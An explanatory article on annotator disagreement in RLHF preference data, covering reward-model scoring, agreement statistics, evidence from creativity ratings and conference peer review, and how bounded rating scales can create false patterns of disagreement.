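# Does disagreement concentrate on the worst outputs in human preference data, and should reward models treat low-consensus comparisons differently?

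## What is a low-consensus comparison?

A low-consensus comparison is a pair of language model outputs for the same prompt where annotators, the people who rate or compare outputs to produce training data, split over which output they prefer. These pairs appear in preference data, the records of people's choices that developers use to shape how chatbots behave. Developers usually train the chatbot on this data indirectly. They first fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

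A split vote has to be converted into a number somewhere in that chain. A comparison that divides annotators three to two can enter training as a win for one response or as a near-tie, or it can be left out. The choice matters more if split comparisons differ systematically from the rest, for instance if they tend to involve the worst outputs.

### From votes to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preference data and fits a reward model to it. In the third step, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and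 optimising hard for a proxy tends to exploit its faults.

Preference datasets collect votes in different ways. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not record a tie. Lambert notes that training then used only which response won, not the strength of the preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) sent each pair to three to five annotators, who chose among three strengths of preference in either direction. It also left out the tie, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, but added the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each and a tie option.

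Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. Each visitor votes on the answers to their own prompt, so a pair of outputs normally gets only one vote. Five people would surely have disagreed about some of these pairs, but a single vote can't show which ones.

To turn votes into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

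P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded winner. If the winner already leads by 3, the penalty is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the penalty is about 3.05, and the scores shift a good deal.

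The formula assumes that the chance of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores don't show whether an output is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Similarly, Lambert points out that the chosen answer in the data may be wrong, and may have won only because the other was worse.

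The formula also assumes that all annotators vote from the same scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when annotators differ, pooling their comparisons produces a single score that depends on who voted, how often, and how the training procedure combined their votes, rather than a neutral "human preference".

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It makes them look more consistent than they are, since two people who vote by tossing fair coins will agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, adjusts for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* defines kappa as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse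 than chance. If annotators agree on 75% of two-way votes and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.5. When annotators also rate how strong their preferences are, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite strong preferences much more heavily than opposite slight ones.

Published kappas depend heavily on how much disagreement researchers filter out before calculating them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw preferences. They then kept only the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where those votes still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average vote rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 for a successor dataset of over 40,000 pairs and attribute that agreement partly to filtering. Zhang and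 colleagues, who kept the disagreements, report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences they derived from HelpSteer2 ratings.

With ratings, as opposed to votes, kappa can miss agreement that is plainly there. Suppose five annotators score four outputs out of ten:

| Annotator | Output W | Output X | Output Y | Output Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
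| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

All five annotators rank the outputs in the same order, but no two give the same output the same rating. Percentage agreement is zero, and multi-rater kappa is about −0.13. The annotators differ only in severity, so if they vote as they rated, they will agree unanimously on any pair of these outputs. The same thing happens outside language models. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that raters can agree on which of two faces is more attractive while one rater gives both faces higher ratings.

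The intraclass correlation deals with this by splitting the variance in a set of ratings into variance from the items, variance from the raters' severity, and a remainder, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* explains. The consistency version ignores severity and equals 1 for the ratings in the table. The absolute-agreement version counts severity as disagreement and equals 0.66. Which version to report depends on what the raters are for. *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a help page for the rating-analysis software Winsteps, distinguishes raters who should act as "rating machines", matching each other at least 90% of the time, from "independent experts", whose ratings should vary.

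Intraclass correlations can mislead when we compare good work with bad, because they measure disagreement relative to how far apart the items are. If we keep only outputs W and X from the table, the absolute-agreement figure falls from 0.66 to 0.17. The annotators' scores haven't changed, but W and X are closer together than the full set was. A low correlation among weak items may only mean that those items are similar.

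The variance of a single output's ratings avoids that problem and is the natural measure of dispersion, or how widely annotators' ratings of the same output are spread. In the table, this variance is 2.5 for every output, from the weakest to the strongest.

### Why votes split

A three-to-two vote can happen because the quality gap between the outputs is small, so minor details decide each annotator's choice. It can also happen because dispersion is large, so that even if one output is clearly better on average, some annotators see a serious fault where others see none.

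Votes alone do not show whether two outputs have similar scores or the judgments are noisy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) presents a more general Bradley-Terry model that divides the score difference by a noise scale, which can vary from prompt to prompt. A score difference of 0.4 with a noise scale of 1 gives output A a 60% chance of winning, and so does a score difference of 2 with a noise scale of 5. Multiplying both quantities by the same factor never changes the predicted votes. The standard model fixes the noise scale at 1 for all comparisons, so it can account for an evenly split vote only by giving the two outputs nearly equal scores.

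Zhang and colleagues attach the spread to each output instead of to the prompt. In their model, each output has a mean reward and a variance, and a vote depends on the difference between two draws, one for each output. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two outputs' variances, minus a term for how much annotators' judgments of the two move together. In the table above, every output has a variance of 2.5, but an annotator who is harsh on one is equally harsh on the rest, so the last term cancels the variances and the differences do not vary at all. Spread therefore splits votes only to the extent that an annotator's harshness or leniency differs between the two outputs.

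Letting annotators mark ties and rate the strength of their preferences helps to distinguish a small gap between outputs from a large dispersion among annotators. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1% among pairs with nearly level win rates. This fits the idea that small gaps produce ties, but the data compare whole models rather than single outputs, and two models can also come out level because voters who prefer one are balanced by voters who prefer the other. Strength of preference is more informative than ties. Two opposing "slightly better" votes are consistent with a small gap, while two opposing "significantly better" votes are hard to explain without real dispersion. Zhang and colleagues found strong disagreements of this kind in 11% of MultiPref pairs.

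Even one person's slight preferences are often unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 where they had first called the winner slightly better. The sample is tiny, but 59% is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

Chance also affects which comparisons look divided. If each of five annotators independently has an 88% chance of preferring A, all five will agree only about 53% of the time. A single dissenter is therefore weak evidence of anything, and "low-consensus" is better understood as a matter of degree than as a sharply defined category.

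### Bad outputs and pairs that contain them

The quality gap is how far apart two outputs are. The quality level is how good they are in absolute terms, and a pair can have two good outputs, two bad ones, or one of each. Recording only the winner does not show which of these cases applies. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) object to standard comparison data because it lacks this information, so a reward model trained on it can rank outputs but may pick the least bad of several unacceptable ones. They let annotators reject every output, which gives the reward model a fixed zero, with positive scores for outputs that people would accept over rejecting everything.

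Arena's "both are bad" button collects similar information. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) treat a press of the button as a sign that even the better answer fell below the voter's threshold for acceptability. They examined 1.26 million votes between models that had not changed. Voters pressed the button 17.1% of the time on average, and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Evidently, people's judgments of the gap between two answers can stay the same while their judgments of the answers' absolute quality become harsher, and an output that was acceptable in 2023 might count as bad a year later.

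Now take five outputs, again with scores out of ten from five annotators:

| Output | Ratings | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 8, 9, 8, 9, 9 | 0.3 |
| Disputed 1 | 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 4.3 |
| Disputed 2 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| Hopeless 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Hopeless 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Annotators disagree widely about how bad Disputed 1 is, but all five prefer the good output to it because the gap in quality is much larger than their disagreement. The two hopeless outputs show the reverse. Annotators agree exactly about each of them, but with no tie option they have to choose between equals, and five random choices are unanimous only about 6% of the time. The vote between the two disputed outputs also splits, three to two, but this time because the annotators see them differently.

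Disagreement about a bad output means that people's judgments of that output vary, while disagreement about a pair containing one means that their votes split. Either can happen without the other. Pairs with one good and one bad output usually have a wide quality gap, so votes on them should split less than votes on two bad outputs, even if judgments vary equally for all outputs. A fairer test compares pairs of bad outputs with pairs of good outputs that have the same gap.

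Released datasets often lack the very bad pairs and the very divisive pairs that such a test needs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid response, as well as pairs with large disagreements. That is a sensible way to clean training data, but it removes many of the pairs needed for the test.

Asking whether disagreement concentrates on the worst outputs means asking whether annotators' judgments of a single output spread more widely as the output gets worse. It also means asking whether, among pairs with the same quality gap, votes split more often when both outputs are bad than when both are good. Whether reward models should treat low-consensus comparisons differently is a question about the final policy. Does it produce better outputs, and fewer very bad ones, if its reward model drops split comparisons, gives them less weight or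 records how the votes divided, than if the reward model treats the majority's choice as a plain win?

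## Do people agree less about poor work than about good work?

The most direct evidence that judges disagree more about weaker work comes from a study of children's creativity tests. The effect was strong in one of the three tasks, weaker in another and close to zero in the third. Because a large machine learning conference accepts few of its submissions, two committees reviewing the same papers mostly agree on what to reject and often disagree on what to accept, which can look like evidence that people agree more about poor work.

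### Children's creativity tests

Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, gave 387 American pupils aged 8 to 12 a 27-item test with three tasks. In the uses task, children thought of a surprising use for an object such as a backpack. In the examples task, they gave a surprising example of, say, something loud. In the sentence task, they finished a sentence such as "On the playground, the kids..." in a surprising way. The paper's total of 10,449 responses (387 × 27) includes 788 items that children left blank.

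Five research assistants rated every response for originality on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not know who had written a response or how the others had rated it, and they read all the responses to a prompt before rating any of them. They were asked in training to expect a bell curve, with most responses at 2, 3 or 4. The average rating was 2.99.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliably the judges' combined ratings order the responses, was 0.844. Their intraclass correlation for exact agreement was only 0.224. Alpha is higher partly because it describes five judges together, and combining their ratings cancels out individual quirks. By a standard formula, an alpha of 0.844 implies a consistency of about 0.52 for a single judge. The remaining gap between 0.52 and 0.224 presumably comes from some judges rating more severely than others.

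Dumas and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of each response's five ratings. Differences in judges' severity add to this variance. But a judge who rates everything a point lower adds about the same amount of disagreement to weak and strong responses, so severity alone should not make weak responses look more disputed.

To test whether judges disagree more about weak responses, we first need to know which responses are weak. The judges' average rating is a poor guide because, on a scale with fixed ends, the average limits how much the ratings can vary. Dumas and colleagues instead measured originality with a text model that represents words as points in a space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. A response's originality is its distance from the prompt. The model was trained on text for children, mostly from children's books. "Screaming", as an example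 of something loud, scored a low 0.281. A girl's response that on the school bus she saw "everyone was fairies" scored 0.916.

The study then used a penalised regression to find what predicted the variance of a response's ratings. This method shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, which reduces the risk of keeping chance patterns in the data. The candidate predictors were the task, the originality and length of the response, the time the child took, and facts about the child such as age and gender, along with every pairwise combination of these. The regression kept seventeen predictors. Originality was the strongest, with a coefficient of −0.80 and a standard error of 0.09, so less original responses drew more disagreement. If the regression predicts the logarithm of the variance, as models of this type usually do, a rise in originality from 0.281 to 0.916 would cut the variance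 by about 40%.

Together the 17 predictors accounted for 72% of the variation in disagreement. That is surprisingly high, since a variance calculated from only five ratings is quite noisy, so the result is worth checking on new data.

### Where the effect disappears

The coefficient of −0.80 applies only to the uses task, and only to boys whom their schools had not identified as gifted. For other responses the regression makes an adjustment. It adds 0.33 for the examples task, 0.66 for the sentence task, 0.36 for girls and 0.32 for gifted pupils. Adding these up gives a slope for each group, where a negative number means more disagreement about less original responses:

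| Task | Boys | Girls | Gifted boys | Gifted girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| Examples | −0.47 | −0.11 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| Sentence | −0.14 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.54 |

Gifted pupils made up only 15.5% of the sample, so the columns for non-gifted boys and girls matter most. In the uses task, judges clearly disagreed more about unoriginal responses. In the sentence task, the slope is slightly negative for boys and slightly positive for girls, so originality and disagreement are barely related overall. The small values in the table are too uncertain to interpret individually, since the adjustment for the sentence task alone has a standard error of 0.12.

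The judges couldn't see a child's gender or school record, so the differences between groups must come from what the children wrote. Dumas and colleagues suggest that girls with highly original responses may have written more about magic, and that judges disagreed over whether magic is automatically original. This is a guess from reading the responses, which they did not code for magical content.

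The paper attributes the main effect to the judges all working in a creativity laboratory. People who study creativity care most about highly original ideas, so they might judge those more consistently than dull ones. This is plausible, but the study had no other panel for comparison. It also fits poorly with the sentence task, where the same five judges were no more consistent on original responses.

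The disputed responses suggest another explanation. Asked for a surprising use for a toothbrush, one child wrote "When it is alive it can brush your own teeth", and the ratings ranged from 1 to 5. Judges could disagree about this response because brushing teeth is a toothbrush's most ordinary use, but a living toothbrush is a new idea. The text model only measures how far apart the words are, and "brush" and "teeth" are close to "toothbrush", so it probably scored the response as unoriginal. If many disputed responses were like this one, the finding is partly about clever ideas in plain words, and less about poor work.

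The model can also overrate originality. One gifted pupil completed "At a sleepover, we..." with "Studied", which the model rated as highly original because studying and sleepovers rarely appear together in children's books. Three of the five judges thought it was fairly ordinary, and the ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Some of the positive slopes in the sentence task may come from responses like this, which are far from the prompt in vocabulary but not obviously inventive.

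Even a perfect measure of originality would not measure overall quality. The authors told the judges to ignore whether an idea was feasible or useful, so an original but useless idea should have scored well. Longer responses also drew more disagreement, and in many other settings people would consider a longer, more developed answer better. A child who designed a heated, illuminated lunch box from the inside of a lightbulb got ratings from 3 to 5, and the authors suspect that the judges disagreed about what the main idea was.

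The result also comes from a single laboratory's panel, which had helped develop the test and was told to use the extremes of the scale rarely. If judges followed that instruction more strictly at one end of the scale than at the other, the slope would change even if their opinions of the responses stayed the same.

### Does asking for creativity raise disagreement?

An earlier result seems to contradict this one. According to Dumas and colleagues, *Missing creativity* (Forthmann, Holling and colleagues, 2017) found that judges disagreed significantly more about ideas from people told to "be creative". If that instruction produces better ideas, better ideas may be harder to agree on. Dumas and colleagues describe the finding as potentially related to their own because instructions might influence judges as well as participants.

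The instruction to be creative did seem to raise the quality of the ideas. *A New Perspective on the Multidimensionality of Divergent Thinking Tasks* (Forthmann, Bürkner and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from the same project, in which 249 people listed unusual uses for objects and two judges gave each person's list a single rating from 1 to 5. Too few lists received the lowest rating to analyse that step of the scale when people were told to be creative, and too few received the highest when they were told to produce as many ideas as possible.

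However, the instruction changes more than quality. People who try to be creative tend to list fewer but more varied ideas, and the 2017 study also found that judges disagree more when they have to give one rating to a larger and more diverse list. Variety could therefore explain some of the extra disagreement, and comparing instructions can't separate its effect from that of quality.

The 2019 analysis tested whether one underlying ability could explain ratings at every step of the scale. It could when participants were told to be creative. When they were told to produce many ideas, the ability to avoid the lowest rating correlated at only 0.35 with the ability to move from a 3 to a higher rating, although that estimate is very imprecise. So ratings of the more creative lists fit a single ability better, even though judges had disagreed more about them. Both can be true because two judges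 can each use a scale coherently and still disagree about particular lists.

Another comparison weakly suggests that people agree less about better work. In *Engaging in Creativity Broadens Attentional Scope*, three judges' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.811 when averaged over all of a person's ideas, and 0.680 when averaged over the two ideas that the person considered most creative. An average of two ideas retains more of each judge's quirks than an average of many. People's favourite ideas may also be more similar in quality than their complete lists, which would lower the correlation even if the judges disagreed no more.

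None of these comparisons separates severity, meaning how harshly judges rate overall, from disagreement about particular ideas. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) separated the two in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*. They had untrained members of the public rate 2,091 ideas from 80 people, one at a time. Differences in severity made up 27% of the variance in people's scores for unusual uses of objects, and 57% for the consequences of imaginary events, such as humans no longer needing sleep. All other disagreement between the judges, together with random error, made up at most 18% in either task.

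If the judges in the children's study resembled these, they disagreed mostly about how generously to score. They might have mostly agreed if asked which of two responses was more original.

### Two committees for the same papers

Conference reviewers disagree in a different way. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

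Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper, a part for the reviewer's severity, and a part for the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion contributed about as much as shared judgment, and severity contributed much less. Differences in personal opinion, unlike differences in severity, would split votes. But the calculation assumes that opinions vary equally for all papers, so it can't show whether they vary more for bad ones.

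Cortes and Lawrence nevertheless concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". Their evidence was citations. Seven years after the conference, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had a correlation of 0.05 with the papers' citation counts, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The difference is probably real, given standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04.

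Still, 0.22 is a weak correlation. Scores account for about 5% of the variation in the rejected papers' citations, and one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The correlation for accepted papers is probably lower in part because their scores, all from the top quarter, cover a narrower range. More importantly, how well scores predict citations doesn't show how much reviewers agree, since they can all praise a paper that few people later cite.

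The second experiment, in 2021, had a larger sample. Its committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time. If the conference repeated its reviews, about half of the accepted papers would therefore be rejected, while most rejections would stand.

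The acceptance rate alone explains why the committees appear to agree strongly about bad papers and weakly about good ones. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If they had chosen at random, the second committee would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the first accepted and accepted 22.7% of those it rejected. The actual disagreement rates were about 65% of those chance rates in both cases.

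One committee accepted each disputed paper and the other rejected it, so there are as many disputed acceptances as disputed rejections. Because the committees accepted few papers and rejected many, the same 203 disputes make up a large share of the acceptances and a small share of the rejections. If the committees had accepted three quarters of the papers and still disagreed on 203, rejections would have looked arbitrary and acceptances reliable.

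Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these are also counted as agreements in the 23.0% disagreement rate. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

### Raising and lowering the bar

A better test is to vary the acceptance threshold and see how agreement changes. Beygelzimer and colleagues did this using the presentation categories and the papers that committees marked as close calls. They report how much better the committees did than chance, which is equivalent to kappa.

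Kappa will probably fall somewhat under a stricter bar even if reviewers are equally unsure about every paper, because few papers are clearly above a very high bar. The last column below estimates kappa in that case, assuming that average scores follow a bell curve and that the two committees' scores correlate at 0.586, as their final scores did in 2021.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | Actual kappa | Kappa if reviewers were equally unsure about all papers |
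|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At the conference's real acceptance rate of 22.7%, agreement is about what equal uncertainty would produce. At stricter cutoffs it falls further than expected, so reviewers may agree less about the very best papers, but the evidence is thin. The 3.1% row covers papers that the committees chose for talks or special mention. The committees agreed on only three of these, while equal uncertainty would predict about seven, and chance could easily account for the difference. They also chose these papers partly for their likely interest to a broad audience rather than their quality.

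Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers who had handled disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Reviewers were particularly inconsistent about ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. So even if people agree about obviously poor work, they can disagree sharply about work with a serious fault that is easy to overlook.

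### Other evidence from reviewing

*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) offers only weak evidence that poorer work causes more disagreement. Among papers with exactly three first-round reviewers, those that drew stronger opinions also drew more severe reviews, and their reviewers were more likely to split. But all of these papers were eventually published. Editors usually reject a paper that three reviewers condemn, so a harshly reviewed paper that was published probably had at least one supporter. That selection could produce the pattern even if reviewers agree about bad papers. The papers with demanding reviews also went on to have more impact, so they are a poor stand-in for the worst work.

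Disagreement among reviewers can also raise or lower a paper's chances of acceptance, depending on its average score. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), wider disagreement went with slightly more acceptances among 7,255 low-scoring papers, where one enthusiastic reviewer may be enough to get a paper accepted. It went with fewer acceptances among high-scoring papers. Both relationships concern what happens after reviewers disagree, so we can't tell from them which papers reviewers disagree about most.

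When raters check work against explicit criteria, its quality may hardly affect how much they agree. In *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma*, raters checked whether medical papers had reported 31 required items. They disagreed slightly less about papers from higher-impact journals, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.684), and a journal's impact is only a crude guide to how well a paper is reported. Agreement varied far more with the rater's training. Kappa with the senior rater was 0.93 for a doctor trained in this kind of research and 0.55 for a researcher experienced in a different kind.

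### Which tasks show which pattern

Only the uses task in the children's study shows clearly greater disagreement about weaker responses. The difference is smaller in the examples task and almost absent in the sentence task, even though the same judges used the same scale. When judges rate whole lists of ideas, they disagree somewhat more about the better lists, but the lists also differ in length and variety, which makes the comparison less clear. Conference review data are consistent with similar disagreement at most levels of quality and perhaps more about the very best papers.

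These results don't fit a general rule that people agree less about poor work. Disagreement more likely depends on how much room a response leaves for interpretation. Judges have little to argue about when an answer is simply dull, but they divide over one that could be either silly or clever, or one with a fault that only some of them notice. If this explanation is right, people would disagree more about weak answers only on tasks where many of those answers are ambiguous.

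## Could the rating scale produce this pattern by itself?

The rating scale could produce this pattern by itself if most of the outputs are fairly good. On a scale from 1 to 5, an output can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, so ratings of the best outputs can't vary much. An output that averages 3 might have received all 3s or an even mix of 1s and 5s. A plot of rating variance against average rating may therefore show more disagreement about the weaker outputs, even if people's opinions vary equally at every level of quality.

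### How the ends of the scale limit disagreement

Suppose five annotators rate two outputs on a scale that stops at 5. Their opinions of the worse output are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and their opinions of the better one are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. They disagree equally about both, with a variance of 0.5. But the annotator who wanted to give a 6 has to give a 5, so the variance of the better output's ratings falls to 0.2.

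The variance is largest when people give only 1s and 5s. If a share p of them give a 5, the average m is 1 + 4p and the variance is 16p(1 − p), which works out as

largest variance = (m − 1)(5 − m)

This is 4 in the middle of the scale and zero at either end. The usual formula for a small sample of n ratings multiplies this value by n/(n − 1). *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) cites earlier work by Taylor and colleagues, who concluded that standard deviations from rating scales are a poor way to compare agreement between samples because they depend on the average rating.

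Real ratings rarely divide between the two extremes. Researchers who test the quality of speech, images and video have proposed that the variance is usually a constant fraction of its maximum. They call this the SOS hypothesis, after "standard deviation of opinion scores". Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison*, write it as

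variance = a × (m − 1)(5 − m)

where a is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the ratings are as divided as the average allows. With a = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Average rating | Largest possible variance | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If all the outputs in a dataset have average ratings between 3 and 5, the expected variance falls from 0.8 to zero as quality rises. For outputs spread evenly over that range, the correlation between average rating and expected variance is −0.97. The correlation is zero for outputs spread evenly over the whole scale and +0.97 for outputs spread evenly between 1 and 3, where a researcher would conclude that people disagree most about the best outputs.

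Even random voting can produce this curve. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) introduces a model called BinoVotes, in which each rating is in effect 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. The coin lands heads more often for better items. The model doesn't make bad items more contentious than good ones, but the variance of an item's ratings is always a quarter of the maximum possible for its mean rating, so it peaks in the middle of the scale and falls to zero at the ends.

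For the same reason, the average spread of ratings is a biased way to compare whole datasets. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *KonVid-150k* that datasets rarely cover the scale evenly, so they compare values of *a* instead. They give 0.11 to 0.21 as a reasonable range for video studies.

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure moods. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.18 between neuroticism and how much people's negative emotions vary. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels* explains that some researchers suspect bounded scales are partly responsible, because someone who almost always reports the lowest level of sadness has little room to vary. In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues (2018) found that the variability of negative emotions in people with borderline disorder may be due entirely to their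 average level.

### How well the curve fits real votes

In *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, Pieper and Voran (2026) fitted the curve to 16 datasets of speech, image and video ratings and got values of *a* between 0.145 and 0.255. They concluded that the curve describes the main trend but not all voting behaviour.

The curve can predict more agreement than is possible. With a = 0.2, it predicts a variance of 0.078 for an item that averages 4.9. But people vote in whole numbers, so the lowest possible variance at that average is 0.09, which occurs when 90% of votes are 5s and 10% are 4s. With this value of a, the predicted variance is impossibly low for any average above 4.75 or below 1.25.

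Pieper and Voran therefore proposed a curve that is flatter in the middle. In the dataset with the least disagreement, their fitted variance is 0.52 at an average of 3, 0.48 at 4 and 0.35 at 4.5. In the dataset with the most disagreement, the variance at those averages is 1.00, 0.79 and 0.49. So the ceiling may reduce disagreement only a little as the average rises from 3 to 4, and much more as it rises from 4 to 5.

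Single items can also stray from the curve. In the dataset with the least disagreement, 28% of the files had ratings at only two neighbouring values, such as 3 and 4, even though at least 18 people rated each file. An item's average rating limits how much people can disagree but doesn't determine how much they do, so quality could still have a real effect on disagreement.

Pieper and Voran say that when they have seen asymmetry between the two halves of the scale, they could trace it to missing or limited data. That suggests people disagree no more about bad recordings than about good ones. But they report no formal test of this, and their curve is symmetrical by design, so it couldn't reveal a difference. People also probably have less to disagree about when judging the sound of a phone line than when judging a chatbot's answer.

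### When one vote changes both figures

Calculating quality and disagreement from the same few ratings creates another false pattern. Suppose every output in a dataset is equally good, and for each one 90% of people would give a 5 and 10% would give a 1. If five people rate each output, chance alone produces these results:

| Number of 1s | Share of outputs | Average rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
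| None | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| One | 33% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Two | 7% | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Whenever most ratings bunch near the top and a few fall lower, outputs that happen to get a low vote look both worse and more disputed, even if all the outputs are identical in quality and equally divisive. Collecting more ratings per output weakens the effect, since each vote then moves the average less.

A middling average can also come from real disagreement. Ten 3s average 3, and so do five 1s and five 5s. If most outputs in the dataset are good, both outputs will rank near the bottom. The second will then count as a bad output that people disagree about, even though half the annotators thought it was excellent.

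In media testing, Pieper and Voran treat consistently two-sided votes as a sign of a badly designed experiment or poor voting. That makes sense for sound quality, but less so for a joke or an answer about politics. Seufert (2020), in *Statistical methods and models based on quality of experience distributions*, recommends analysing the full distribution of ratings because averages can mislead. Doing so here would at least show which low averages come from people who agree that an output is bad.

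### Agreement within a narrow band of quality

Intraclass correlations fall when a researcher keeps only items of similar quality, even if people disagree as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed how far it can distort conclusions about grant review. An earlier study had found zero reliability among reviewers of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. Other authors then cited this finding to argue that peer review is completely arbitrary.

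Erosheva and colleagues instead analysed the full range of submissions in two sets, one of 2,076 applications to the NIH and one of 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Reliability in the two sets was 0.34 and 0.37 for a single reviewer, and 0.61 and 0.64 for the average of three. But when they kept only the top-rated applications, the estimates were zero or almost zero until the subset included about 70% of the pool. When they kept only the lowest-rated, the estimates stayed near zero until the subset included more than 40 to 45%.

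Someone who saw only the worst 40% of applications, or only the best 40%, could therefore conclude that reviewers can't agree about work of that quality. Erosheva and colleagues take the difference between the two cutoffs as a sign that reviewers are better at telling weak applications apart than strong ones. However, the weak applications may have differed more from one another. Reviewers also used the best possible score but were reluctant to use the worst, which may have bunched the strong applications' scores together.

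Statistical corrections for range restriction don't help here because they assume that disagreement is the same at every level of quality, which is the assumption we want to test. Erosheva and colleagues also mention reporting the variance of reviewers' scores directly. That avoids range restriction, but the limits of the scale still affect the variance. In both sets of applications, reviewers disagreed most in the middle of the range, as we would expect from those limits.

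### Ways around the problem

Measuring quality independently, as Dumas and colleagues did with a text model for children's answers, prevents a stray vote from changing both the quality and disagreement figures. However, the top of the rating scale still limits how much judges can disagree. In their study, the judges' ratings averaged almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the effects of the ceiling and the floor probably largely cancelled out. Those effects wouldn't cancel out for chatbot answers that average 4.

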